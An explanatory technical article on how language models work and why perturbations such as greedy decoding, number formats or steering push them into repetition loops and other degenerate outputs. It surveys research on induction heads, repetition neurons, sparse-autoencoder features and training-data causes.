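# Why perturbed language models fall into specific degenerate outputs

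## How a model picks its next token, and what it means to perturb one

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. The text is mostly fluent in ordinary use. A perturbation is any change that takes the model away from normal operation, and it can make the model break down, usually in one of a few recognisable ways: a phrase repeats without end, Chinese characters appear in an English answer, the model misreads an ordinary-looking string, or sentences turn into word salad. Degenerate output is text that no longer contains what the user asked for.

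In an early demonstration, reported in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. When they searched for a highly probable continuation, the output soon kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. When they drew tokens at random from the model's full set of probabilities, the story turned to cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and stopped making sense. The two runs used the same weights and prompt and differed only in the rule for selecting tokens.

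Such failures raise two questions. The first is why models commonly fail in these few ways when so many other outputs are possible. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) puts the number of possible 20-token continuations at about 10^94 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The second question is how much a failure reveals about the numbers inside the model at the time.

### One token's path through the network

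Nearly all current language models are transformers. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) describes the whole computation using the dimensions of GPT-2 small, which is tiny by present standards but has the same general design as its successors. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token has an input embedding, a list of 768 numbers learned in training. The network adds to it a second list that encodes the token's position in the text, and the sum is the token's first hidden state.

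Twelve blocks then update this vector in turn. Each block has an attention step and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. An attention head computes a query for the current position, compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. GPT-2 small has twelve such heads in each block. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the text is "refund order please", and the head at the last position puts 31% of its weight on "refund", 44% on "order" and 25% on "please". The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and compresses them back to 768.

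Both steps add their results to the vector that was already there. This running sum is the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate. The additive design has a useful consequence, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell out. The final scores split into a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding, so researchers can measure how much each component directly contributed to a given word. (The split is exact only if one treats the scale of the last normalisation as a constant.)

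Normalisation comes before every attention and MLP step and once more at the end. In its classic form, it subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Pakniyat proves that this puts every hidden state on a sphere whose radius is the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 27.7 for GPT-2 small. Learned gains and offsets then adjust the result. Llama 2 and many other models skip the subtraction and only rescale. In both forms, doubling the whole residual stream changes nothing for the next component. But if one added vector is far longer than everything else in the stream, it makes up nearly all of the normalised vector, and the rest shrinks towards zero. Several of the failures that follow from strong perturbations depend on this effect.

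### From hidden state to score

After the last block, the network uses the final hidden state at the last position to score every token in the vocabulary. Each token has an output embedding, a vector of the same size as the hidden state, and the token's raw score, or logit, is the dot product of the two. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, write it in a form that shows what goes into the score:

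logit = length of the hidden state × length of the token's output embedding × cosine of the angle between them

A token can score highly because its embedding points the same way as the hidden state, or because its embedding is long. Hydari and Iqbal's toy customer-service model shows each effect separately. The model has four possible next tokens and a hidden state of (1.0, 0.5), which has a length of 1.12.

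| Next token | Output embedding | Length | Cosine | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.24 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.637 |
| escalate case | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.202 |
| ask to clarify | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.12 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.142 |
| deny request | (−1.0, 0.0) | 1.00 | −0.89 | −1.00 | 0.019 |

The embeddings for "look up order" and "escalate case" point in exactly the same direction as the hidden state, but the first is twice as long, so its dot product with the hidden state is twice as large (2.50 against 1.25). A learned bias of 0.1 then raises the score for "escalate case" to 1.35. The embeddings for "escalate case" and "ask to clarify" are equally long, so their scores differ only because of direction and this bias. In real models, embedding lengths vary systematically, for instance between languages with a lot of training text and languages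 with little.

The hidden state has the same length for every candidate token at a given step, so changing that length widens or narrows the gaps between the candidates' scores without changing their order. Those gaps determine the probabilities.

### Turning scores into a choice

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Before this step, each logit is divided by a number called the temperature. At temperature 1, the toy model gives "look up order" a probability of 0.637. This rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2, where the other three options become more likely overall. Ignoring biases, doubling the length of the hidden state has the same effect as halving the temperature.

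A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, and software usually does the same when the temperature is set to zero. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after removing unlikely candidates. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.8, the toy model keeps "look up order" and "escalate case", whose probabilities total 0.839, and rescales them to 0.76 and 0.24. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) points out that top-p sampling amounts to greedy decoding when p is 0 and to sampling from all tokens when p is 1.

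Holtzman and colleagues cut the tail because its tens of thousands of tokens, though each very improbable, together have enough probability that a long passage will probably include some of them. A bad token then becomes part of the context for everything after it. They also observed that the group of tokens worth keeping ranges from one to about a thousand depending on the context, so a fixed k fits poorly.

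The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to pick the next one. Ordinary generation never changes a token once it is chosen. Later tokens do not change the hidden states at earlier positions either, so the software can store the keys and values for those positions instead of recomputing them.

### Where a perturbation can enter

The input is the simplest place to perturb a model. Many models are designed to receive a special marker at the start of a text, and a program that leaves it out changes the input without changing any visible words. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested the effect of such a marker in an artificial setting, where the model Pythia-410m repeatedly replaced tokens in a ring, each based on a few of its neighbours. At very low temperature, the newline token came to fill most of the ring,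 and the most common token held 74.4% of the places. With a start marker added to the model's input, that share was 24.1%.

Weights change when someone compresses a model to fit on a laptop by storing each number with fewer bits, or trains it further on new text. Changing a single decoding setting also perturbs the model, as when a user sets the temperature to zero to get consistent answers. This makes decoding greedy, which the Qwen3 documentation from Alibaba's Qwen team warns can cause "endless repetitions". The documentation recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering.

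Developers can directly alter a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it runs. In steering, they change the hidden state h at some layer to h + αd, where d is a chosen direction vector and α is the strength. A negative α suppresses whatever d represents, which a developer might use to keep a chatbot from slipping into another language.

Directions for steering often come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to describe hidden states in simpler terms. A hidden state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, few of which mean anything alone. The autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection from the Qwen team, convert it into a list of roughly 64,000 features, set all but the strongest 50 or 100 to zero, and rebuild the original vector from the rest. Training with this limit tends to produce features that are active only on a narrow kind of text. To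 find out which kind, researchers compare a feature's activity on texts with and without some property, or ask a language model to summarise the passages where it is most active. In one case, the Qwen team traced stray Chinese in an English answer to a strongly active Chinese-language feature, and the Chinese disappeared when they suppressed that feature. The rebuilt vector is only an approximation, and researchers infer a feature's label from examples. The team also left hidden states of extreme length, most of them at the first token, out of the training data, so these autoencoders are least informative about the massive activations that matter in some of the worst failures.

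Serving hardware is the least obvious source of perturbation. It can change the text even under greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that on fast chips the order depends on how many requests are being processed together. When two tokens have almost equal scores, that digit can determine which one is picked. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's answer to one prompt under greedy decoding changed from the 58th token onwards when the prompt ran in a batch of 8 identical copies. In batches of 32 and 128, the answer matched the one from running alone, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

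Number formats have a larger and better-measured effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared runs of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems across hardware and batch configurations. More than 90% of the answers diverged in BF16, a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, kept the hardware fixed and switched between two 16-bit formats. This changed the text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the task. Of 100 mathematics prompts to the small model TinyLlama, 59 diverged, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied at the point where the outputs split. Where the outputs agreed, the typical gap between the top two was 5.9.

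A perturbation can change a model's text without making it degenerate. On a coding test in the same study, Qwen2.5-3B produced identical tokens in the two formats only 26% of the time, but its programs passed or failed alike in 98% of cases. The same model was less consistent on mathematics, where 19% of its final answers switched between right and wrong. Its output did not collapse in either test. A small perturbation usually moves a model from one sensible continuation to another, and only some perturbations lead to degenerate output that the model does not recover from.

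### Attractors, literal and loose

The usual word for such a place is "attractor", a term from the mathematics of systems that change step by step. An attractor is a state or cycle that a process reaches from many starting points and tends to return to after a small push.

Suppose a language has three tokens, A, B and C, and the next token depends only on the last one. Let A lead to B, B to C, and C to itself. Starting from A, the text runs A, B, C and then repeats C forever. C is a fixed point, meaning a state that maps to itself. It is also an attractor, because the text ends there from any start. If someone replaces a C with an A, the text is back at C two steps later. If C instead leads to B, the text from A runs A, B, C, B, C and keeps alternating between B and C. This is a cycle of length two, and there is no fixed point. A fixed point need not be an attractor. If A leads to itself,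 B to A, and C to itself, then A and C are both fixed points, but only A is an attractor, because B leads to it. No other token leads to C, so if someone replaces a C with another token, the text never returns to C.

Cutting a real model's context short produces a map like these. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started 17 models from pairs of random tokens, then repeatedly added the most probable next token and kept only the latest two. For Pythia-410m, 44 of 96 starts ended in a token that followed itself forever, most often the newline. These tokens are literally attractors, but the result applies to very short contexts. In four of six models tested with a wider window, these fixed points had vanished by the time the window reached 16 tokens.

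Pakniyat proves that greedy decoding must eventually loop even with a full-sized window. If a model always sees at most its last 1,024 tokens, the number of possible contexts is finite, so decoding must at some point return to an earlier context. The same context always gives the same next token, so the text repeats from there on. (The proof assumes that ties always break the same way and that the arithmetic does not vary between steps.) This explains too little about repetition loops, although Pakniyat takes it as the explanation for them. The number of possible contexts for GPT-2 small has more than 4,800 digits, so the theorem would also hold for a model that wrote good prose for longer than the age of the universe before repeating itself.

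Sampling removes even that guarantee. Any token with a positive probability can appear, so a text can leave a loop at any step, and "attractor" then describes where outputs tend to go and how long they stay. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) shows both senses of the word in an experiment where a model rephrases a sentence, then rephrases the result, 50 times over. Under greedy decoding, the chains typically settled within a few steps into one sentence or a short alternation between near-paraphrases. Under sampling, they went on much longer before any sentence recurred.

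Most loops that people meet in practice fall between these cases. A model under greedy decoding that starts repeating a sentence at its sixtieth token is not yet in a literal cycle, because its context grows with each token and no context has occurred twice. Each repetition adds another copy of the sentence to the context, and the loop must continue because of how the network responds to those copies.

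## Greedy decoding in Pythia: how a repetition loop starts and sustains itself

Pythia is a family of open language models from 2023 that share a training text and differ mainly in size. Under greedy decoding, they loop most of the time. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Matéo Mahaut and Francesca Franzon gave the 1.4-billion-parameter model the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences from that training text and had it continue each for up to 300 tokens. About 82% of the continuations fell into a loop, meaning that from some point on they repeated the same sequence of tokens exactly. The repeated sequence was typically about 25 tokens long, roughly the length of a sentence. On 1,000 openings each, the 70-million-parameter model looped 98.9% of the time and the 6.9-billion-parameter model 83.1%. The smallest model clearly loops most often, but a sample of 1,000 is too small to show whether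 the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion models differ. All three are old models that were not trained as chat assistants. *Qwen-Scope* describes endless repetition as a low-frequency failure in the much later Qwen3 models.

### How one copy leads to the next

Holtzman and colleagues noticed in 2019 that each time a model repeats a phrase, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, and it still looped, even though only 0.02% of sentences in those articles repeat the one before. Given the opening of an article about a lunar crater, the model wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over.

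A model usually gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. To isolate this effect, Xu and colleagues supplied the repetitions themselves, feeding the model 100 copies of each of 3,000 sentences (a third from Wikipedia, a third from books and a third made of random tokens). After a single copy, more than 90% of the token probabilities were above their starting values. The averages kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. This happened even with the random strings, so a sentence need not make sense for the model to repeat it. Real sentences started with higher probabilities and reached their ceiling after fewer copies.

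Greedy decoding is especially prone to repetition loops because it produces high-probability text, which reinforces itself fastest. It also never leaves a loop by chance. For a repeated phrase of 25 tokens, sampling from all tokens reproduces the whole phrase 7% of the time if each token has a probability of 0.9, 78% of the time at 0.99, and 98% at 0.999. Greedy decoding reproduces it every time, even at much lower probabilities, as long as each token ranks first. It therefore gets through the early copies, where sampling would probably have produced something else, and the accumulated copies then make further repetition highly probable.

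Researchers usually attribute repetition loops to the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains the mechanism with the sequence A B C A B. To continue with C, the network needs heads in two layers. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" adds information about B to the hidden state at C. In the later layer, the induction head at the final B matches this information, attends to C and raises the score for C. The mechanism becomes more complicated in large models, according to the review.

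More copies give an induction head more matching positions, which together draw a larger share of its attention away from the rest of the context. As a simplified case, suppose that each matching position attracts half as much attention as all the non-matching positions together. With one copy in the context, a third of the head's attention goes to the right token. With two copies it is half, and with eight it is four fifths. The share rises with each copy but by less each time, much like the measured probabilities. Real heads vary. Saanum (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times. One induction head in layer 15 spread its attention about equally over the copies, as in this calculation, but another attended more to the most recent copy and would gain little from the older ones.

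Models learn to copy because copying helps them predict their training text. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a model whose training did not reward it for copying. It was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. Further training can also weaken self-reinforcement directly. Xu and colleagues fed their model artificial loops and added this penalty for each token:

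penalty = −log(1 − |pₙ − λpₙ₋₁|)

Here pₙ and pₙ₋₁ are the token's probabilities in the nth copy and the one before it. The penalty is smallest when the probability stays level from copy to copy if λ is 1, and when it falls if λ is below 1. After training that was half this and half ordinary training, the model repeated itself much less and was no worse at predicting normal text.

If the copies sustain a loop, preventing the model from attending to them should end it. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, using long prompts designed to provoke loops, for instance by telling the model to draft, correct, expand and start over. With greedy decoding and all earlier text available to attention, between 93.5% and 100% of runs looped until they approached the limit of 2,500 tokens. The researchers then added software that detects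 a loop and deletes the stored keys and values of the repeated passage, so later tokens cannot attend to it. Loop rates fell to between 1.3% and 2.7%. The software also discards some other context, which might have helped by itself, but about 80% of runs still looped with a version that pruned without waiting for a loop.

*LoopGuard* also gives a reason why such loops are so stable. In these models, an attention score depends on a query, a key and the distance between their positions. Once the text repeats every P tokens, the query at position t is almost the same as the one at t − P, and the key at position i is almost the same as the one at i − P. The distance between t and i equals the distance between t − P and i − P, so the two scores are nearly equal and the attention pattern repeats along with the text. The context keeps growing, but the part that determines the next token barely changes.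 This argument assumes that attention has already narrowed to the recent text, so it explains why a loop persists but not how it began.

### The same loop from two kinds of prompt

Mahaut and Franzon suspected that loops with identical text can have different origins inside the network, so they compared loops that had the same tokens but followed different contexts. For the natural condition, they kept the openings that had led to a loop. If the loop began only later in the continuation, they extended the prompt with the model's own text up to the loop's first token. For the induced condition, they prompted the model with only the repeated phrase, written twice. Every induced prompt led to a loop.

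In the natural condition, the loop's tokens had high probabilities from the first cycle, so entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the vocabulary, was low. In the induced condition, the probabilities started much lower and rose steeply, and entropy dropped quickly after the second repetition. The two conditions became similar in later cycles. Some of the initial gap comes from the design, because a natural loop consists of the model's own top choices in their original context, while the induced condition starts from a single copy of a phrase with no context.

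Mahaut and Franzon trained a map that converts each attention head's output into scores for vocabulary tokens. They compared the score for the next token in the loop with the score for the most likely token outside it. A positive difference means the head's output favours the token that continues the loop. Four heads stood out in the 1.4-billion-parameter model (L4H4 is head 4 in layer 4).

| Head | Natural loop | Induced loop |
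|---|---|---|
| L4H4 | jumps at the second cycle, then fades | strong throughout, reaching 0.15 |
| L9H9 | jumps at the second cycle, still near 0.15 by the eighth | falls after the second cycle, below 0 by the eighth |
| L8H12 | settles around 0.15 | negative |
| L10H2 | never above 0.05 | about 0.15 |

L4H4 and L9H9 are active in both conditions, but in a natural loop they reach full strength only at the second cycle, when there is text to copy. A natural loop therefore seems to begin without much contribution from them and to become a copying loop afterwards. In natural loops, almost all the other heads slightly promote continuation, and none clearly works against it. In induced loops, most of them stay close to zero, but a few work against the loop, with values down to −0.18, and this opposing effect grows with each cycle. Mahaut and Franzon do not determine what role these opposing heads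 play.

These values describe what each head's output favours, but the researchers did not switch any heads off, so the loops might have continued without L8H12 or L10H2. In the 70-million-parameter model, the same two heads dominated both conditions, so the separation may exist only in larger models. The results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model are too noisy to confirm this because the researchers ran it at reduced numerical precision.

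The two conditions also responded differently to top-p sampling. For this test, Mahaut and Franzon counted a text as repetitive if it contained any repetition. With p below 0.5 and few copies in the prompt, nearly all texts still repeated something, though often a different phrase from the greedy one. With more copies in the prompt, induced loops stayed close to the greedy text even at high p. Natural loops also continued, but their wording varied more. In one example, the induced prompt was the film advertisement "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download", and the model kept repeating it at p values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The matching natural prompt advertised a Justice League film. At 0.2 the model repeated a variant of that line, at 0.6 it wrote an ordinary sentence about a film with a female lead, and at 1 it produced a listing for "Sonic Boom".

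High probabilities explain part of this stability, since top-p sampling keeps only the top token when its probability exceeds p. But natural loops started with higher probabilities and still changed their wording more. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop draws on more of the context, through many heads, so that a different early token can lead to a different loop.

### Repetition neurons and repetition features

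Each block contains an MLP as well as attention. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, searched the MLPs of four models for neurons that become active in loops. A neuron here is one entry of the expanded vector inside an MLP. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each model and compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the second appearance of the repeated phrase with its average over the 30 tokens starting there. Only a small number of the 294,912 neurons in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose sharply in activation. The neurons with the largest increases kept rising as the loop went on. In all four models, the last layer had the most repetition neurons, and a smaller group appeared in the middle layers.

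Hiraoka and Inui then took 100 new looping texts per model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the point where the loop began. This removed up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings, and they attribute roughly 30% of the problem to these neurons. They also added 1.0 to the same neurons' activations partway through texts without loops, which made many of them loop. In a text about kitchen sink drains, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying in general rather than particular words. However, adding 1.0 to randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so a disturbance with no special connection to copying can evidently cause a loop too.

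Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, looked for sparse-autoencoder features that cause repetition in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They amplified one feature at a time, scored the output for repeated words, and counted the feature as a repetition feature if the score reached 0.4. The scores below are for questions that ask for a list, where some repetition is expected anyway.

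| Condition | GPT-2 small, layer 9 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary features turned up | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Repetition features turned up | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Repetition features turned down | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The high scores in the third row are partly circular, because Yao and colleagues chose these features for their effect on the same score. The reductions in the last row are better evidence, but they mostly disappeared on other kinds of questions. On simple factual questions, the Llama score fell only from 0.15 to 0.14. The features also may not all concern repetition. Those that appeared in more than one set of questions were related to names, times and mathematics. Strongly activating a feature for names may fill the text with names, which raises a word-repetition score without any loop.

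*Qwen-Scope* avoided this difficulty by starting from answers in which Qwen3-8B had looped without intervention. It compared each feature's activity at a token's first occurrence with its activity at the last. Because the token was the same, a feature that only reflected the word would show little difference. Some features rose sharply around the start of the loop and stayed high, while in normal answers they remained near zero. Turning these features up in normal answers made the model loop, and turning them down in looping answers reduced repetition.

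The same features were also highly active during harmless repetition, both when the model restated a request because the user had asked it to and when it copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. The team had expected these cases to involve different features. Training the model to suppress the shared features could therefore damage useful copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) raises a similar concern that switching off repetition neurons might weaken a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

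In the Qwen team's reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Loops are rare in these groups, so ordinary training seldom penalises them. The team therefore used the features to steer one answer in each group towards a loop, so that training had a bad example to penalise. In three Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 30 billion parameters, this reduced looping to a very low level, while the same training without the steered answers reduced it only slightly. The effect on other abilities was mixed. Qwen3-8B improved from 70.1% to 72.4% on a multilingual mathematics test but fell from 71.0% to 69.0% on a test of following instructions.

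### One cause or several

The simplest theory is that induction heads cause all loops. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a version that its proponents call "induction head toxicity", in which these heads dominate the final scores and leave the other heads little influence. The survey also cites evidence that repetition neurons often operate downstream of induction heads and amplify their signal, which would make the two main findings parts of one mechanism.

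Several results do not fit the theory that induction heads alone cause repetition loops. Hiraoka and Inui found no strong match between the layers richest in repetition neurons and those richest in induction heads in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B, and only a partial one in Gemma-2B. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a neuron that amplifies a head's output can be in a later layer. In a more direct test, described in a LessWrong post, removing the induction heads all at once increased repetition, whereas the theory predicts a decrease. The post attributes the increase to side effects of the removal, which is plausible because Hiraoka and Inui also caused loops with random neurons. But if general damage to the network is enough to cause loops, then some loops do not start with induction heads.

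More likely, loops can start in several ways but share much of their later stage. A loop can start because a sentence is very probable in its context, the prompt already contains copies, or something has disturbed the hidden states. Once the text contains two or three copies, the copying heads become active, the repetition features rise and the probabilities climb towards the same high level. This would explain why switching off repetition neurons stops only a minority of loops, while hiding the copies stops nearly all of them. Researchers disagree about how much repetitive training text contributes to loops, as Vera Zúñiga sets out, and this explanation does not settle that question.

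### Overconfidence or uncertainty

Researchers have attributed the start of a loop either to overconfidence or to uncertainty. An overconfident model gives one phrase a much higher probability than any alternative. The high probabilities in Pythia's natural loops support this explanation, as does the finding by Xu and colleagues that probable sentences reinforce themselves fastest. The uncertainty explanation is that a model repeats itself because it has no good continuation. Mahaut and Franzon cite 2024 work by Ivgi and colleagues in which models fell back on repetition when they lacked the knowledge to answer a question, and smaller models did so more often.

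The Pythia curves are weaker evidence for overconfidence than they appear. The prompts include everything before the loop, so the curves begin at its first token and would miss any uncertainty that led the model to the repeated phrase. The curves also cover only texts that looped. Without the probabilities from the other 18% of openings, it is impossible to tell whether those in the loops were unusually high. The survey's more recent account of natural loops favours uncertainty as the explanation. It describes these loops as a fallback that appears very early in training, in which attention collapses onto tokens with little content, such as newlines, and it associates high confidence with the copying circuit that develops later.

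High probability is a poor sign of a loop. One variant of *LoopGuard* intervened whenever the top token's probability stayed above 0.9 for several steps. It often intervened too early, because formatting and other predictable passages also have such probabilities. With this variant, 35.4% of runs still looped, compared with 1.3% for the full version.

The two explanations are compatible if one describes how the loop starts and the other how it continues. A model with no good continuation may spread its probability over many specific words, leaving a generic sentence as the most likely output. Greedy decoding writes that sentence, and each copy makes the next more likely. To test this, researchers would need to record the model's probabilities at each token before the loop and compare them with those from openings that never loop.

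## Which loop a model falls into: training data, weights and model strength

Copying explains how a repetition loop continues, but not why models copy so readily or why different models fall into different loops. One explanation is that models learn repetition from their training text. The other is that the cause lies in the trained network, whose copying heads and repetition features could produce loops whatever text it was trained on.

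### Repetition in the training text

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, attributed repetition to human language itself. They began with a simplified model that chooses each word using only the one before it. A word's inflow is the sum of its probabilities after every possible preceding word. If "the" has a probability of 0.5 after "in", 0.4 after "of" and 0.3 after "on", these three words alone contribute 1.2 to its inflow. Generated text easily returns to a word with high inflow, and each time it does, it may repeat the words that followed before.

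They expressed the risk of repetition as a sum over loops of every length k:

R = Σₖ trace(B²ᵏ) / mᵏ

B is the table of probabilities that one word follows another, and m is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace of B²ᵏ adds up every word's probability of recurring after 2k steps, enough to complete a k-word loop twice. Under greedy decoding, only one word can follow each word, so m is 1 and the sum can grow without limit.

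Fu and colleagues proved that an upper bound on R rises with inflow. A higher bound does not guarantee more repetition, so they also reduced inflow by merging common pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens. In a model trained on Wikipedia, merging cut the share of text inside repeated fragments from 41% with ordinary temperature sampling to 29%, but it did not eliminate repetition. In one sample output, a battalion still joins Operation Iraqi Freedom four times in a row, in different months of 1971.

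In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) varied the training text instead. They sorted the passages in each of five datasets by how often pairs of words recurred, split each dataset into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training text.

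Sorting text by how repetitive it is may also sort it by subject or style. So in a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept all the text but often hid repeated phrases from the model's attention during training. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the results for Wikipedia text under greedy decoding. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

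| Training | Repeated four-word sequences in the output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.6% | 22.0 |
| Random tokens hidden | 22.7% | 23.5 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 2.1% | 28.3 |

Human text in the same dataset scores 0.3%. The intervention removed most of the repetition but made the model noticeably worse at predicting real text. In a further test, hiding the earlier mentions of a word made an ordinary model much less confident about words tied to the topic of a passage but hardly affected grammatical words. This suggests that models learn to copy because articles repeatedly mention their subject, which may explain why the intervention made predictions worse.

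Li and colleagues present this as evidence that the data are the fundamental cause, but the second experiment left the repetition in the text and prevented the network from using earlier copies, and so from learning to rely on them. The result therefore supports both explanations as steps in one process, in which a network learns to copy from repetitive text and the copying then sustains loops. Vera Zúñiga cites supporting 2026 work by Aoyama and Wilcox, in which the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determined whether induction heads formed.

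The inflow theory did worse. Li and colleagues repeated the merging experiment and found that merging only the high-inflow pairs that recurred within a passage worked about as well as merging all of them, although it affected 8% of the words instead of 31%. When they merged an equal number of random high-inflow pairs, the model repeated itself slightly more than with no merging. The benefit seems to have come from removing repetition within passages.

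### The fixed-point census

Vera Zúñiga tested whether models trained on the same text loop alike, as they should if the training text decided everything. The test used the experiment that cuts a model's context to its last two tokens, and each of the 17 models started from 96 random pairs. Two measures place each model in one of four classes. The fixed-point fraction is the share of starts that end in a fixed point. The modal share is the share that end at the most common final token, whether or not the model stays there.

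| Class | Fixed-point fraction | Modal share | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funnel | at least 0.30 | at least 0.30 | many starts lead to one token that repeats |
| Fragmented | at least 0.30 | below 0.20 | starts lead to many different repeating tokens |
| None | at most 0.10 | any | starts lead to longer cycles or keep wandering |
| Borderline | any other combination | | |

Eight of the 17 models were funnels. They came from seven model families and five training corpora, so this behaviour is common. All 17 models stayed in the same class when Vera Zúñiga drew a second set of random starts.

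The main comparison uses models trained on The Pile, a large public collection of English text and code. Pythia-160m and gpt-neo-125m are similar in size, but their fixed-point fractions were 0.432 and 0.052. Vera Zúñiga had committed in advance to withdrawing the claim if these two models fell into the same class. Two recurrent models of similar size, which carry a running summary of the text instead of attending back to it, both scored 0.000. Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers from the same laboratory, so the split is not simply between transformers and other designs. The split also persists across model sizes.

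| Model | Parameters | Fixed-point fraction | Modal share | Most common final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 0.802 | 0.792 | newline |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.432 | 0.432 | newline |
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.458 | 0.453 | newline |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 0.365 | 0.406 | newline |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 0.052 | 0.464 | "side" |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.000 | 0.536 | newline |
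| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.036 | 0.594 | newline |

Six of these seven models end most often at the newline, but only the Pythias stay there. The two larger GPT-Neo models reach it from more starts than most of the Pythias do, and then continue with something else. Vera Zúñiga summarises the pattern as a product:

fixed-point fraction ≈ share of starts arriving at the most common final token × whether that token continues itself

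The second factor is close to 1 for Pythia and close to 0 for GPT-Neo. For Pythia-410m, the product is 0.453 × 1 and the measured value is 0.458. For the largest GPT-Neo, the product is 0.594 × 0 and the measured value is 0.036. The product cannot describe fragmented models, where the fixed-point fraction is at least 0.30 and the modal share is below 0.20, so no second factor between 0 and 1 can make the two sides equal.

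Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus determines which output the text reaches and that something in the weights determines whether it stays there. The evidence for the claim about the weights is stronger. Across all the size-matched models trained on The Pile, including the recurrent ones, the most common final tokens were the newline, "side", "The", "time" and "first", so the same corpus evidently does not lead every model to the same token.

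In ordinary generation, too, it is useful to separate the risk of entering a loop from the probability of staying in it, as *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) does in a study of models with some of their weights removed. Small changes in the probability of staying can greatly affect how long a loop lasts. A model that stays in a loop with a probability of 0.99 at each step has a 37% chance of still being there after 100 steps, compared with 0.6% if the probability is 0.95.

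### What the census can decide

The census shows that corpus and size together do not determine which kind of loop a model falls into, but it does not identify the other factors. Pythia and GPT-Neo also differ in their training schedules and other choices, and Pythia is the only funnel family in the census that was trained on The Pile. A comparison of finished models cannot refute an experiment like the one by Li and colleagues, who changed the training and measured the effect.

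A model in the "none" class can still loop. GPT-Neo must repeat a cycle of several tokens because the number of token pairs is finite. The census distinguishes one-token loops from longer ones, which is a narrower question than whether training text makes models repetitive.

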